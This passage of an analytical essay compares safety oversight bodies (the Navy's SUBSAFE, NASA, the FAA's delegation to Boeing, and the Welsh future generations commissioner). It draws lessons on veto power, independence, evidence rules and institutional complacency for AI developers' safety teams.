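| Origin | Loss of Thresher, 1963 | Loss of Columbia, 2003 | Shortage of FAA engineers | A law passed without an accident |
| What it reviews | Flooding and recovery from it | Technical standards and exceptions | Whether designs meet FAA rules | Long-term planning by public bodies |
| Can it stop work? | Yes, by blocking certification | It can refuse an exception, subject to appeal | It can refuse approval | No |
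| Who appoints and pays? | The Navy, outside the programme manager's control | NASA, outside the project | Boeing, now with FAA approval of individuals | Welsh ministers |
| Evidence required | Signed records of each step | Analysis against technical standards | Tests and analysis, with gaps in what Boeing had to disclose | Plans, reports and published reasons |
| Durability | Complacent by the mid-1980s, then strengthened | Revised soon after it began | Risk of retaliation remained in 2024 | Still in force after ten years, with its main power little used |

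The power to stop work was not enough at Boeing, where the representatives depended on the company they were checking. The Welsh commissioner has neither a veto nor a secure budget. SUBSAFE is the most attractive model because it combines the power to stop work with some independence and strict rules on evidence, although one cannot tell from its record which of these features matters most.

Giving reviewers more power can also make them more likely to be abolished. Two researchers told the Welsh committee about a commissioner for future generations in Israel who could delay legislation. Politicians disliked this power, and the post disappeared after a single term. As a middle course, the Welsh committee recommended that the government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges and transferring the commissioner's appointment and funding to the Welsh Parliament. An AI company's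 executives can close a safety team much more easily than a government can repeal a law, so reviewers with a veto would need the board's protection.

SUBSAFE's rules on evidence would be harder for AI developers to copy than its organisational structure. Engineers know how to test whether a weld is sound, but nobody has an equally settled test for whether an AI model will attack other computers. A developer could therefore have a complete set of signed records and still have run the wrong tests. OpenAI's safety cases have the same problem.

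A developer could still copy SUBSAFE's narrow scope. It could require the check that might have caught Anthropic's wrong setting before testing, and a reviewer could refuse to let a model run without a record of that check. This would leave many dangers uncovered, just as SUBSAFE does not cover fires.

### When the founding accident fades

SUBSAFE also went through a period of neglect. In the mid-1980s, auditors found discrepancies and several components failed, so the Navy appointed senior experts to review the programme. They found that past success had encouraged complacency and that staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy had created an independent safety office in 1985, and the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 gave the review more urgency. It took both the Navy's audits and the Challenger disaster to restore some of the caution that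 followed the loss of the submarine Thresher.

NASA learned less from the Challenger disaster. ISHN's *Report finds fatal flaws in NASA's safety culture* recounts that the agency changed for a time and then gradually returned to its old habits. The shuttle completed 87 flights between the Challenger and Columbia disasters, and each safe return made the remaining precautions look less necessary. The board that investigated the Columbia disaster had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

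This is close to the capability trap that Repenning and Sterman described, in which managers cut prevention and see no harm for a while. The Navy tries to avoid it by reminding staff of the danger. Every year, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and trainers remind them that people were dying during the collapse. Designers and senior managers also routinely go to sea on a submarine's first trials, so they share the risk of their own decisions.

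A safety organisation needs skilled staff as well as institutional memory. Facing cuts and an ageing workforce, NAVSEA began a recruitment effort in 1998 that brought in more than 1,000 engineers but increased the total number of engineers by only 300. Sullivan still told Congress that he worried about the Navy's ability to oversee submarine work properly. An AI developer could likewise keep every rule but lose the experienced safety staff who know when a test result looks wrong.

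Wales has a different problem, because its law did not follow a disaster. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* of the Welsh Government found that the law's success had come more from leadership and commitment than from established practice. Such success may not survive a change of leaders. OpenAI introduced most of its strict controls in the months after the Hugging Face breach, so it is too early to know whether they will last.

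### Famous cases are a biased sample

People study SUBSAFE because of its clean record and the 737 MAX because it crashed, so neither case was chosen at random. If 20 organisations had safety programmes with no effect, and each had a 10 percent chance of a disaster in any decade, about 13 would still have clean records after 40 years. Anyone looking for a model to copy would probably choose one of those 13 and find plausible reasons for its success.

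Evidence from disasters has the opposite bias, and the same hindsight problem as evidence from the AI incidents. Other manufacturers' representatives may have felt as much pressure as Boeing's did while approving aircraft that never crashed. The FAA delegates work to dozens of companies, so it could survey the representatives at all of them every year and check whether the companies where they report the most pressure later have the most safety defects.
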